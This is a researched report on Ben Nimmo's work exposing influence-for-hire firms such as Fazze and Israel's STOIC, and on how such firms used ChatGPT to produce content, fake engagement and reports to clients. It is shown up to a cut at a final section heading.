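# Ben Nimmo's reporting on influence-for-hire firms, including Israel's STOIC

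## Who is Ben Nimmo, and what had he found about hired firms before 2024?

Ben Nimmo investigates online influence operations at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. States run many of these operations, but private companies known as influence-for-hire firms run some for paying clients, often alongside ordinary marketing. OpenAI named one such firm, Israel's STOIC, in May 2024, three months after Nimmo joined. He had already dealt with hired firms while at Facebook. The 2021 case of Fazze, a marketing agency, shows how such a firm worked before chatbots could write its posts.

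Nimmo has no technical training. He studied medieval languages and literature, worked as a journalist in Eastern Europe and came across Russian influence activity in the Baltic states in the early 2000s, he told the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto in a recorded conversation, OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). He has researched influence operations since 2014. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and directed investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika from 2019 to 2021, according to the biographical note in Jackson and Smith (2022), *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations*. By August 2021 he was leading threat intelligence on influence operations at Facebook (now Meta), where he spent three years. He started at OpenAI in February 2024, according to a Washington Post profile reprinted in the Sun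 Journal, and OpenAI still listed him as principal investigator in June 2026. He has therefore studied influence operations from outside the platforms, using only public data, and later from inside a social network and an AI company.

Facebook and OpenAI define influence operations slightly differently. In May 2021, the Columbia Journalism Review reported Facebook's definition as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". OpenAI's definition, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), depends on whether the operators conceal their identity or intentions. In practice, Facebook acts on a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which fake accounts must be central to the effort. If a foreign or government actor is behind such a campaign, Facebook removes everything on its platforms that belongs to the operation and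 to the organizations running it, according to its *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021). This harsher rule applies to a foreign marketing agency even if no government has hired it. Investigators may attribute an operation to a firm without learning which client paid for it.

### What a platform can see and what an AI company can see

Facebook's investigators can examine accounts, posts, followers and advertising payments, and can often tell which country the operators are working from, but they cannot read an email that a marketing agency sends to a YouTuber. During the second phase of the Fazze campaign, they found no activity on their platforms aimed at France or Germany, although Fazze was writing to influencers in both countries.

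OpenAI can see an operation at an earlier stage than a social network can. Its investigators can see the prompts an operator types and the drafts that come back, and sometimes documents the operator never meant to make public. Russian accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026 had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A social network would seldom have such reports. But people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI investigated the claimed successes separately.

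OpenAI may not know what happens to a draft after the operator copies it out. Nimmo gave Sciutto the example of a user, probably linked to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to monitor Uyghurs' travel. OpenAI could read the plan but had no evidence on whether anyone built the system. Operators also spread their work over several AI models, as in a Chinese case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each AI company may have only part of it.

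Investigators can use prompts to spot one user doing unrelated jobs, which may point to a hired firm. An operation that OpenAI calls Stop News produced articles in line with Kremlin policy on Ukraine and Africa. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for promotional copy for small companies in north-western Russia and for unlicensed online gambling. Nimmo thought this looked like a PR firm with several clients, and warned against assuming that a government runs every operation that serves its interests. He based the idea of a PR firm on the mix of work, which is suggestive but weaker evidence than a named firm or a contract.

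### The Breakout Scale

Neither kind of company can easily say whether an operation made a difference. In *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper, Nimmo proposed comparing operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. He refined the scale in a chapter of the Jackson and Smith volume, from which these examples come.

| Category | What places an operation there | Nimmo's example |
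|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms but no breakout from the community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
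| Four | Mainstream media report the material uncritically | The Los Angeles Times embedding two tweets by Russian trolls in a 2017 article |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or major influencers amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

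The lower categories depend on how many platforms carry the material and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. A page with thousands of followers who already agree with it can therefore be in Category One. An operation needs help from outsiders to reach Category Four or Five. A journalist can help without endorsing the claim, since uncritical coverage is enough to bring it to new readers. Nimmo ranks celebrities above the press because a candidate's remark prompts coverage in many outlets at once, while a pop star reaches people who may not follow the news. An operation can also skip categories, as Secondary Infektion did when Corbyn moved it from Two to Five. In 2020 a call for violence was enough for Category Six, the top category, but the 2022 chapter requires a real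 effect or a specific and credible risk of one.

The scale measures how far a message spreads, which Nimmo calls "potential impact" because a message has to reach an audience to sway it, and may fail even then. It does not measure whether anybody changed their mind. Nimmo would rather treat a long campaign as a series of moments than give it a single number. The Chinese operation Spamouflage, for example, stayed mostly in Category Two but briefly reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

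Another difficulty, described in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, is that some operations try to build relationships inside a community and don't need wide exposure, so they score low even when they achieve their aims. The AI company Anthropic made the same point in April 2025, after it found a commercial service using its model Claude to help run fake personas for clients.

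### Fazze, 2021

On August 10, 2021, Facebook announced that it had removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts linked to the agency Fazze, and had banned the agency. Nimmo and his team wrote the analysis in the company's report.

Fazze was a broker between advertisers and social media personalities. RFE/RL's *Meet The Murky Russian Network Behind An Anti-Pfizer Disinformation Drive In Europe* found that its website gave a London address, but the British company register had no firm of that name. Reporters traced it to AdNow, a digital marketing company with British and Russian arms. When Haynes and Carmichael emailed the people who had approached influencers, the messages bounced back from AdNow's domain (*The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot*, 2021). A former employee told Meduza (*Act like you have the passion*, 2021) that he had applied in autumn 2020 for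 a job supervising foreign bloggers, at 25,000 rubles ($340) a month, paid informally. He mostly pitched them food supplements and online games, so the anti-Pfizer campaign came out of a working advertising business.

Fazze's campaign ran in two phases. In late 2020 the operators acquired two batches of fake Facebook accounts that posed as Indian users and probably came from account farms in Bangladesh and Pakistan. In November they began posting blogs and petitions in English and Hindi on sites such as Medium and Change.org, accusing AstraZeneca of manipulating the trial data for its COVID-19 vaccine. In December they promoted these with memes, many using scenes from the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, to suggest that the vaccine, which uses a chimpanzee adenovirus, would turn people into chimpanzees. About 10,000 Instagram posts carried the campaign's hashtags between December 14 and 21,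 but the work there was crude, and for several days the operators attached Portuguese hashtags to Hindi memes. Nimmo later told EUvsDisinfo that Russian and Chinese operators use ChatGPT, which Fazze did not have, to clean up the language errors that once gave them away.

After five months of silence, the operators began attacking Pfizer. On May 14, 2021, they published articles on Medium, Reddit and ethicalhacker.org within about 90 minutes. Each article claimed that hackers had broken into AstraZeneca, and included a blurry table in which Pfizer's vaccine had a much higher "casualty rate" than its rivals. Four days later, the operators used one of their Facebook accounts to register on a British forum for medical students, where they posted the whole 12-page document. The next day, a second wave of articles on other websites cited the first wave as a source. The fake Facebook accounts shared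 links only after that, in health and news groups mostly aimed at Americans. The table counted people who had died at some point after vaccination, from any cause, in countries where more people had received Pfizer's vaccine.

Nimmo called the campaign "a cross-platform disinformation laundromat" in a press briefing, according to The Moscow Times' *Facebook Closes Russia-Based Coronavirus ‘Disinformation Laundromat’*. The false claim starts with an anonymous agency and passes through a forum post, an article and a second article that cites the first. As in money laundering, each step makes the origin harder to see. Finally, someone the audience already trusts, such as a favorite YouTuber, repeats the claim, and viewers have no reason to suspect that it came from a marketing office in Moscow.

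Fazze tried to pay influencers for that last step. On May 19 one of its representatives wrote to Léo Grasset, who runs a French science channel on YouTube, and offered him 2,000 euros. Mirko Drotschmann, a German journalist with more than 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, received a similar offer. In a brief written in poor English, Fazze told influencers to avoid words like "advertising" and to present the material as their own view. It also directed them to a genuine Le Monde article about a leak from the European Medicines Agency. The article contained nothing about vaccine deaths, but citing it would make the table look credible. Both men pretended to be interested so they could learn more, then published the exchange. Nimmo said at the briefing that Fazze had counted on influencers not doing "their own homework", but that two of them did. He described the Pfizer phase to CyberScoop and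 other reporters as "an influencer operation, rather than just an influence operation".

At least four more influencers in France and Germany then said that they had refused. Two others, the Indian YouTuber Ashkar Techy and the Brazilian prankster Everson Zoio, probably accepted. Both had taken part in earlier Fazze promotions, and both posted videos that followed the brief, then deleted them after a German journalist asked questions.

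The rest of the campaign reached almost nobody, by Facebook's figures. The Instagram posts got around 1,000 likes in total, and the two petitions got fewer than 1,500 signatures. Nimmo's team did not place Fazze on the Breakout Scale, but most of this activity fits Category Two. Zoio's video is harder to place. He had more than three million Instagram followers, which meets the wording of Category Five, but Nimmo mentions no payment in his examples for that category. If a firm can buy amplification, a high category may reflect the client's budget as much as the appeal of the message.

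Nobody has established who the client was. Fazze refused to tell Grasset, and Facebook's report lists the question as open, noting that hired operations let the beneficiary hide its involvement. Circumstantial evidence points to Russia, which was then selling its own vaccine, Sputnik V. Each phase coincided with regulators' deliberations over the vaccine it attacked. The numbers in the Pfizer table overlap almost exactly with ones that Sputnik V's Twitter account had posted in April, and Russian state television had shown similar ape images in September 2020, as Meduza's *You damn, dirty apes* pointed out. Yulia Serebryanskaya, who owned AdNow's Russian unit until 2018, had worked for the ruling party, United Russia. But anyone could have copied a public tweet or a television graphic, and Serebryanskaya's party work doesn't show who hired Fazze. Neither Meduza nor RFE/RL found evidence of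 state involvement, and the Russian embassy in London denied any interest in undermining vaccination.

Ewan Tolladay, one of the two directors of AdNow's British arm, told the BBC that he knew nothing about the contract and that both the British company and Fazze were closing. According to Romania Insider's *Călin Georgescu’s campaign for Romanian presidency supported by pandemic-era Russian disinformation network* (2024), the Financial Times reported in December 2024 that AdNow, by then based in Bulgaria, had channeled advertising money to supporters of the Romanian presidential candidate Călin Georgescu. AdNow's new owner, a Georgian citizen, denied any part in Russian disinformation.

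## What did STOIC do, and who paid for it?

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used hundreds of fake social media accounts to defend Israel's war in Gaza to Americans and Canadians. Meta and OpenAI named the firm at the end of May 2024 but did not name a client. Within a week, The New York Times and Haaretz reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the work. The ministry denies this. Reporters got further in identifying STOIC's client than they had with Fazze, whose client remains unknown.

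### The accounts come to light

The researcher Marc Owen Jones reported the first accounts in early February 2024. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council lab that Nimmo had co-founded, followed up on February 14. Its report, *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024), describes more than 130 accounts on X that attacked UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, mostly in replies to US politicians. Their main accusation had just appeared in American newspapers, which reported on an Israeli intelligence dossier alleging that 10 percent of UNRWA's staff in Gaza had ties to Hamas. On February 1, more than 80 accounts repeated that figure over 250 times in identical words.

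The accounts were easy to recognize as fakes. Ten of them used the name Rachel Cohen. One claimed to be a middle-aged African American woman but used a man's name and photograph. Of the 114 accounts that DFRLab examined closely, 111 were created on just two days in September 2023, before the Hamas attack of October 7, so the operators probably took them from an existing stock.

In March, Benjakob's *Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA* (2024) reported that an Israeli watchdog group, FakeReporter, had found hundreds of fake accounts promoting three supposed news sites to Democratic lawmakers. Nine days later, DFRLab found a Canadian branch by watching what the UNRWA accounts liked and reposted. The branch promoted United Citizens for Canada, which claimed to be a non-profit run by worried Canadians and warned of "violent Islamic movements". DFRLab's *Inauthentic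 campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) counts at least 50 supporting accounts on Facebook, 18 on Instagram and more than 100 on X. Many had computer-generated faces, one of which still carried the watermark of the website that produced it. Meta had begun removing the accounts, but DFRLab could not tell who ran them.

### Meta and OpenAI name the firm

Meta's investigators began with DFRLab's February findings and looked for matching activity on their own platforms. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) attributed the network to STOIC on May 29. Nimmo is not among its five authors because he had already left Meta for OpenAI. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group. It also banned STOIC and sent it a cease and desist letter.

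About 2,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts, about 500 followed the Pages, and fewer than 100 joined the Group. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram, according to a New York Times article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024). FakeReporter's count includes X and Meta's does not, but neither count is a good measure of readership, because the operators appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

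The operators also struggled to keep the network running. Meta's automated systems disabled many of the accounts before the investigation began, and the operators kept replacing them, probably with accounts from account farms. They were better at hiding their location, which they did by routing traffic through North American servers. Real users who replied to the comments often called them propaganda.

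OpenAI published its own findings on May 30, 2024, in *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, which covers STOIC and four operations from Russia, China and Iran. Nimmo is the only listed author. STOIC's operators used OpenAI's models to write web articles and short comments, and to invent people to post them, with biographies that varied by age, gender and location. They also asked the models to research real people, specifically Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. The models refused to supply personal information, and OpenAI did not explain why the operators wanted it.

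Much of the output was fake engagement. One account would post a comment about Gaza on Instagram or X, and others would reply with comments generated by the same models. The operators were careless here too, sometimes replying to the same post from two accounts with the same face.

OpenAI found six main topics:

| Topic | What the accounts posted | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| UNRWA | Criticism of the agency, including alleged links to Hamas | United States |
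| Canada | Warnings about "radical Islamists" | Canada |
| US universities | Claims that pro-Palestinian protesters promoted antisemitism and terrorism | United States |
| Qatar | Claims that its investments threatened the American way of life | United States |
| Histadrut | Praise for the federation and its leaders, in Hebrew | Israel |
| India | Criticism of the ruling BJP and praise for the opposition Congress party | India |

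The operators also appeared to be preparing a campaign for Ghana, but OpenAI gave no details of it. OpenAI later exposed an operation around Ghana's 2024 election, which a different firm ran.

Four websites posed as the work of activist groups: United Citizens for Canada, The Good Samaritan, Non-Agenda and UnFold Magazine. The Good Samaritan mapped American universities, marking those it rated safe for Jewish students with green dots and the rest with red. Non-Agenda and UnFold Magazine rewrote articles from outlets such as CNN to favor Israel, according to FakeReporter's analysis in the Times.

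Hardly anyone outside the network responded. The operators posted many of their comments under unrelated posts by famous people, presumably to reach their audiences. One complaint about Qatar "buying up" America appeared below a post on Donald Trump's taste in music. The Canadian campaign's YouTube channel had one video, with no views as of April 25. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which meant it was active on several platforms but outsiders had not significantly amplified it. Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts, so OpenAI warned that its engagement figures might be incomplete.

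The nickname "Zero Zeno" combines "zero", for this lack of engagement, with the name of Zeno, who founded the Stoic school of philosophy. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), lists the case as activity by STOIC, "because technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". A firm that loses its ChatGPT accounts can still write its own comments or use another model.

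*In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (Michigan Public, 2024) quotes Nimmo telling reporters that the five operations had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". A model can write the text, he said, but operators without "distribution systems to land it in front of people" will struggle. He also warned against complacency, because operations that fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". STOIC fits his argument well: it could produce a conversation among five invented Americans within minutes, but it had no way to make real Americans join in.

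### The reaction in India

India was a minor part of the operation. The network began targeting it in early May, during a general election, and OpenAI said it had disrupted "some activity" there less than 24 hours after it began. Indian readers learned of this on May 30, two days before the final phase of voting, and many of them thought India was a bigger part of the operation than it was.

Republic World's *What is Zero Zeno?* described the whole campaign in its headline as a covert operation to influence Indian elections. Organiser's *OpenAI report reveals Israeli firm STOIC's AI-driven anti-BJP, pro-Congress propaganda* (2024) described it similarly. Firstpost's *'Very dangerous threat'* (2024) quoted Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a BJP minister, on a "very dangerous threat" to democracy. According to Business Standard, he said it was "absolutely clear and obvious" that influence operations against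 his party were the work of, or on behalf of, "some Indian political parties". OpenAI had not named an Indian client or offered evidence that one existed. The BJP also complained that OpenAI should have told the public when it first detected the activity. That criticism is fairer, though the activity amounted to a day of unread comments, and an early announcement would have given them far more publicity than STOIC had.

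OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the confusion. The summary at the top of its case study lists "anti-BJP" content alongside the Gaza material without indicating how small the Indian part was. One Israeli newspaper wrongly reported that the content favored India's ruling party.

The 24-hour figure covers only what OpenAI could see and stop. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (December 2024) described five accounts with Indian names that had sent messages to Indian politicians. Two criticized the BJP on May 12 in replies to one of its members of parliament. DFRLab could not prove that STOIC ran the accounts. If STOIC did, the Indian campaign probably outlasted OpenAI's intervention, although nothing suggests that it reached many voters.

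### One client or several?

STOIC's operators reused accounts for different subjects. An account that had posted about Canada might later post about the United States, India or the Histadrut. The accounts therefore seem to have belonged to the firm, which could use them for its next job.

The mix of subjects suggests, but doesn't prove, that STOIC had more than one client. UNRWA, Qatar, the American campuses and Canadian Muslims could all belong to one campaign about Israel's standing abroad. Praise in Hebrew for Israeli trade union leaders doesn't fit that campaign, and an Israeli ministry would have no obvious reason to attack India's governing party. But a firm might instead run a small trial to impress a prospective client, or post about local politics to make its personas more convincing.

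The Histadrut told Calcalist that it had never hired STOIC and had learned of the posts from the newspaper's questions. Calcalist's *Who's behind the Israeli startup blacklisted by Meta and OpenAI?* found no record of STOIC in Israel's company registry. It identified the founder and chief executive as Ido Stossel, a political activist who had worked for Israel's Labor Party and was one of several Israeli consultants on the Albanian Socialist Party's 2021 election campaign. The firm's website offered research on political opponents and an AI system that would create content and distribute it "organically". STOIC's media adviser declined to comment.

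### The reporting on the ministry

On June 5, 2024, the Times reported that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles Israel's relations with Jews abroad, had hired STOIC and allocated about $2 million to the campaign. It cited four current and former ministry members and documents about the operation. Its source for the budget was a message its reporters had seen, and it quoted no contract or record of payment.

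The Times also reported that the work began in October 2023, when dozens of Israeli technology startups received invitations to urgent meetings where they could become "digital soldiers" for Israel. Members of several ministries attended the first meeting, in Tel Aviv, and recordings show that participants heard about running "digital campaigns" for the country. STOIC's accounts later focused on more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats, including Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader. One Israeli official said that other companies might have run further campaigns.

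Haaretz's *Israel Secretly Targeted American Lawmakers With Gaza War Influence Campaign* (2024), published the same day, agreed that the ministry had commissioned the operation, but added that a different party carried it out, for fear that exposure would cause a crisis for Israel. One candidate for the job was Voices of Israel, which received half its original funding from the state. It denied any connection to the campaign. The two newspapers' accounts leave some doubt about whether the ministry dealt with STOIC directly or through an intermediary.

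The ministry denied involvement and told the Times it had no connection to STOIC. The minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of "slander against IDF soldiers and the State of Israel", according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024). STOIC did not respond to the Times and declined repeated requests from Haaretz. But a source inside the ministry told Haaretz that the ministry funds unofficial campaigns as well as official ones. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an investigation in response to the reports.

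The ministry was probably STOIC's client for the Gaza campaign. Two newspapers reached that conclusion, one using insiders and documents. The main weakness is that every witness is anonymous, and the same people may have spoken to both newspapers. Neither article links the ministry to the posts about the Histadrut or India, so even if the reporting is right, it identifies the client for only part of STOIC's work.

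### Why the companies could name STOIC but not its client

Meta told CyberScoop that it identified STOIC using "a combination of technical and behavioral indicators" but would not describe them, in case operators learned to avoid detection. Outsiders therefore could not check Meta's finding until FakeReporter published its own evidence.

FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024) describes how the watchdog linked the network to STOIC. Its researchers looked up the server behind an address associated with The Good Samaritan and found that it hosted four other sites. These included United Citizens for Canada and Serenity Now, which urged young anarchists to oppose a Palestinian state on the grounds that they should oppose all states. The operators had accidentally exposed the sites' source code, which referred to an account on GitHub, a service where programmers store their work.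 The account's name closely matched that of a STOIC co-founder. It held two projects, "stoico_back" and "farm_back", and the second was a basic tool for creating and managing social media users.

This is good evidence that STOIC built the network, but it doesn't show who paid. A client can approve a budget in a meeting or a private message without touching a fake account, so a platform's investigators may have nothing to find. OpenAI called STOIC "for-hire" without saying who had hired it. David Agranovich, who co-wrote Meta's report, said in CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry* that such services sell influence "while hiding the client who's behind them". To identify the client, the newspapers needed people who knew about the arrangement and were willing to talk.

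Later accounts sometimes confuse these two findings. In December 2024, DFRLab credited FakeReporter, along with the Times and Haaretz, with finding that the ministry had funded the campaign. FakeReporter's June document traces the network to STOIC but contains no finding about who funded it.

### What has come out since

Canada's foreign ministry looked into the campaign in June 2024. It corroborated "elements" of the allegations, though a spokesperson declined to say which, but could not "decisively attribute" the campaign to a state, according to the Toronto Star's *Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign* (2024). The ministry still raised its concerns with the Israeli government.

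In a December study, DFRLab identified more than 50 additional X accounts that may have belonged to the same network. The accounts accused Qatar of paying for the American campus protests, and at least 12 promoted The Good Samaritan. Forty-three of them last posted on May 28, the day before Meta named STOIC. Their main hashtag, #QatarBuysAmerica, was mentioned 289 times in April and May, including by the network itself. DFRLab considered a link to STOIC possible but difficult to prove, partly because X had by then suspended most of the original accounts.

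Israel has since spent far more on acknowledged influence work. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* counts 17 firms that registered to work for Israeli interests in 2024 and 2025, under a US law that requires agents of foreign governments to disclose their clients. Israeli clients have spent more than $100 million on this registered work since 2023, about 50 times the reported budget for STOIC.

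## How do the hired firms work, and what do their clients get?

STOIC's operators ran hundreds of accounts, but hardly anyone outside the network replied to them. OpenAI has since found other firms with similar results. These firms sell activity that a client can count, such as comments, followers and published articles, and they sometimes fake the audience's reaction. OpenAI can trace their work from first pitch to final report because the operators use ChatGPT for paperwork as well as propaganda. OpenAI's website credits the Philippine and Ghanaian case studies below to OpenAI rather than to Nimmo.

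### The pitch

Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to study posts about President Bongbong Marcos, pick themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words. It then asked ChatGPT for sales pitches and statistics about this covert campaign, probably to show its current client and win new ones, according to OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025). The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels that promoted Marcos's agenda. Investigators found the channels, which posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of accounts that posted the firm's comments on them. OpenAI did not name a client, and comments praising Marcos don't show that he or anyone in his government paid for them.

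The firm posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. Of those OpenAI found, most had no replies, likes or shares, and none had more than nine. A prospective buyer therefore couldn't tell from accurate output figures whether anyone had noticed the comments.

Rybar, a pro-Russian network, could offer clients its own audience, with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to the network who asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, setting up a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of amplifiers. The same user edited a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents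 and organize large events. Another plan, for Madagascar, included inflaming protests.

OpenAI calls this operation "Fish Food" because its members used ChatGPT to feed content to Rybar, whose name is Russian for "fisherman", and to other accounts. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, less than a third of what the Israeli ministry reportedly allocated to the STOIC campaign. Investigators could not find any activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals. The proposals are good evidence of what Rybar was willing to do and what it expected to charge, but they don't show that anyone bought its services.

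### Production

A single job can involve people in several countries. The operation that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities arrested in 2025. Its operators worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably from Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI connected the Pakistani part to a for-hire actor that it did not name. The user there had received instructions calling for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. At that rate, 50 accounts would need 1,000 posts a day, which would be hard for a small office to write without a chatbot.

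The operators ran six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, all registered on October 14 and 15, 2025. They filled the Pages with short general news articles and translated articles about Rudnev, then generated comments for their own articles. When Rolling Stone Argentina called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", they complained about its journalism under the magazine's posts about music. Some comments cited an article that seemed to refute the magazine, under the byline of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. A Russian-speaking user in the operation had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared. Fazze's operators had cited their own material in a similar way in 2021. OpenAI did not say who commissioned the work, though the subject suggests a private interest more than a government's.

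OpenAI inferred that a marketing company ran Stop News because the operation mixed pro-Kremlin articles with advertisements for Russian businesses and online gambling. A marketing company might take on both kinds of work, but a government propaganda office would have little reason to advertise a casino. OpenAI had neither a company's name nor a customer's instructions.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that investigators saw this mix in 2024 and again in 2025. One employee earning money on the side could produce the same pattern, but this is less likely when it lasts a year. Comm&Sense offers some support for the inference, since its accounts also combined political comments with commercial marketing, and OpenAI could connect them to a named company. But the mix of work doesn't show who paid for the political part, and a marketing company can have a government client.

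To make a video, the Stop News operators would give ChatGPT a long Russian text, ask it to turn the text into a script and translate the script into French, and then request a description and hashtags that would do well in searches. For the most elaborate videos, they split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each, apparently to use in another company's video generator. One caption contained a French mistake that was absent from ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that nobody who knew French had checked the finished video.

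### Supplying the audience

The clearest example of fake engagement comes from Ghana. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) links DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, to a campaign for Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia in the December 2024 presidential election. The campaign centered on Empowering Ghana, a website that claimed to represent a youth initiative but gave a street address in Australia. The site had accounts on Instagram, X, YouTube and other platforms.

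The operators would ask ChatGPT for 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, and a single account would post all 30 in reply to one Empowering Ghana post. Many of the initiative's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in favor of Bawumia. OpenAI subtracted the operators' 30 and estimated that real people had left zero to two comments on most of these posts.

The Instagram account also appeared to have around 900,000 followers. According to Instagram's transparency settings, 54 percent of them, or about 486,000, also followed the same account about Australian legislation. Half a million people interested in Ghanaian politics would have little obvious reason to do that, so someone probably inflated both accounts with the same fake followers. There is no evidence that the remaining 400,000-plus followers were real either.

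The same initiative had 1,535 followers on X and just over 1,500 subscribers on YouTube. Ghanaians may prefer Instagram, so these figures don't give the true size of the Instagram audience, but they make a real following of several hundred thousand hard to believe. The movement probably had a few thousand followers at most, and almost none of them commented, but a client who opened the Instagram page would have seen what looked like a popular youth movement with a busy discussion under each post.

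The client may have known that the followers were fake. A candidate's supporters might have wanted a large follower count to impress voters, in which case the fake followers were part of what they paid for. Or DigitSol could have bought the followers to impress the client. OpenAI did not identify the client, and its evidence fits both explanations.

### The report to the client

Operators also have to account for their work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans who blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, and most of their posts drew little or no visible response. They also had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports. One report on Facebook discussed combining ordinary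 posts with paid advertisements and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, much as any digital agency might propose to a commercial client.

Firms usually report on their own work, so they can make weak results look strong by choosing which true figures to include. By August 2025, Stop News had a YouTube channel with an AI-generated newsreader and about 255,000 views across 50 videos. That total would look respectable on its own, but an honest report would also need the operation's other results. Its main X account had 172 followers, and no post on it had more than four retweets. On TikTok, one video had 63,300 views and another had 87. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

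There is better evidence of outright exaggeration by a Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark". Its members reported to an unknown superior and claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It is unclear whether the superior was a paying client. A hired firm has at least as strong a motive to exaggerate, because its next contract may depend on what it reports.

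### How far the work spread

OpenAI rates operations on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, and few rise above Category 1 or 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). STOIC was in Category 2.

| Operation | Who ran it | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five | Comm&Sense | 2 | Thousands of comments on two platforms, with very little response |
| Ghana election campaign | DigitSol | 2 | Several platforms, but no sign that real people or mainstream media spread the content |
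| Stop News | Probably a marketing company | 3 in 2024, then 2 in 2025 | Apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional |
| Fish Food | Accounts linked to Rybar | Top of 3 | Wide spread on social media, but no mainstream coverage |
| Trolling Stone | Several groups, including a for-hire actor in Pakistan | Low 4 | Argentine news sites published some of its articles |

OpenAI's first rating of Stop News depended on the operation's apparent "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating. The apparent partnerships had misled professional investigators for a time, and a client with less expertise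 and no access to the evidence would have had little chance of detecting the deception.

Trolling Stone got the highest rating in the table despite having one of the smallest audiences. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts drew fewer than ten reactions. It reached Category 4 because regional news outlets ran some of its articles, although OpenAI could not confirm how the outlets came to publish them. Rybar, with well over a million subscribers, stayed in Category 3 because no mainstream outlet picked up its content. An operation rates higher on the scale when its content spreads beyond its own channels, and publication on a small news site counts even if few people read it. Firms may also be able to buy this kind of publication, since Rybar's list of services included paid articles.

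An Iranian operation got further with articles than any of the firms in the table. From July 2025 to October 2026, its operators published almost 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve the drafts and write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets carried the articles, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial campaign for hire but could not identify who ran it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the same operators' social media comments in Category 2. According to Johnson, even the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

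### AI text or an existing audience?

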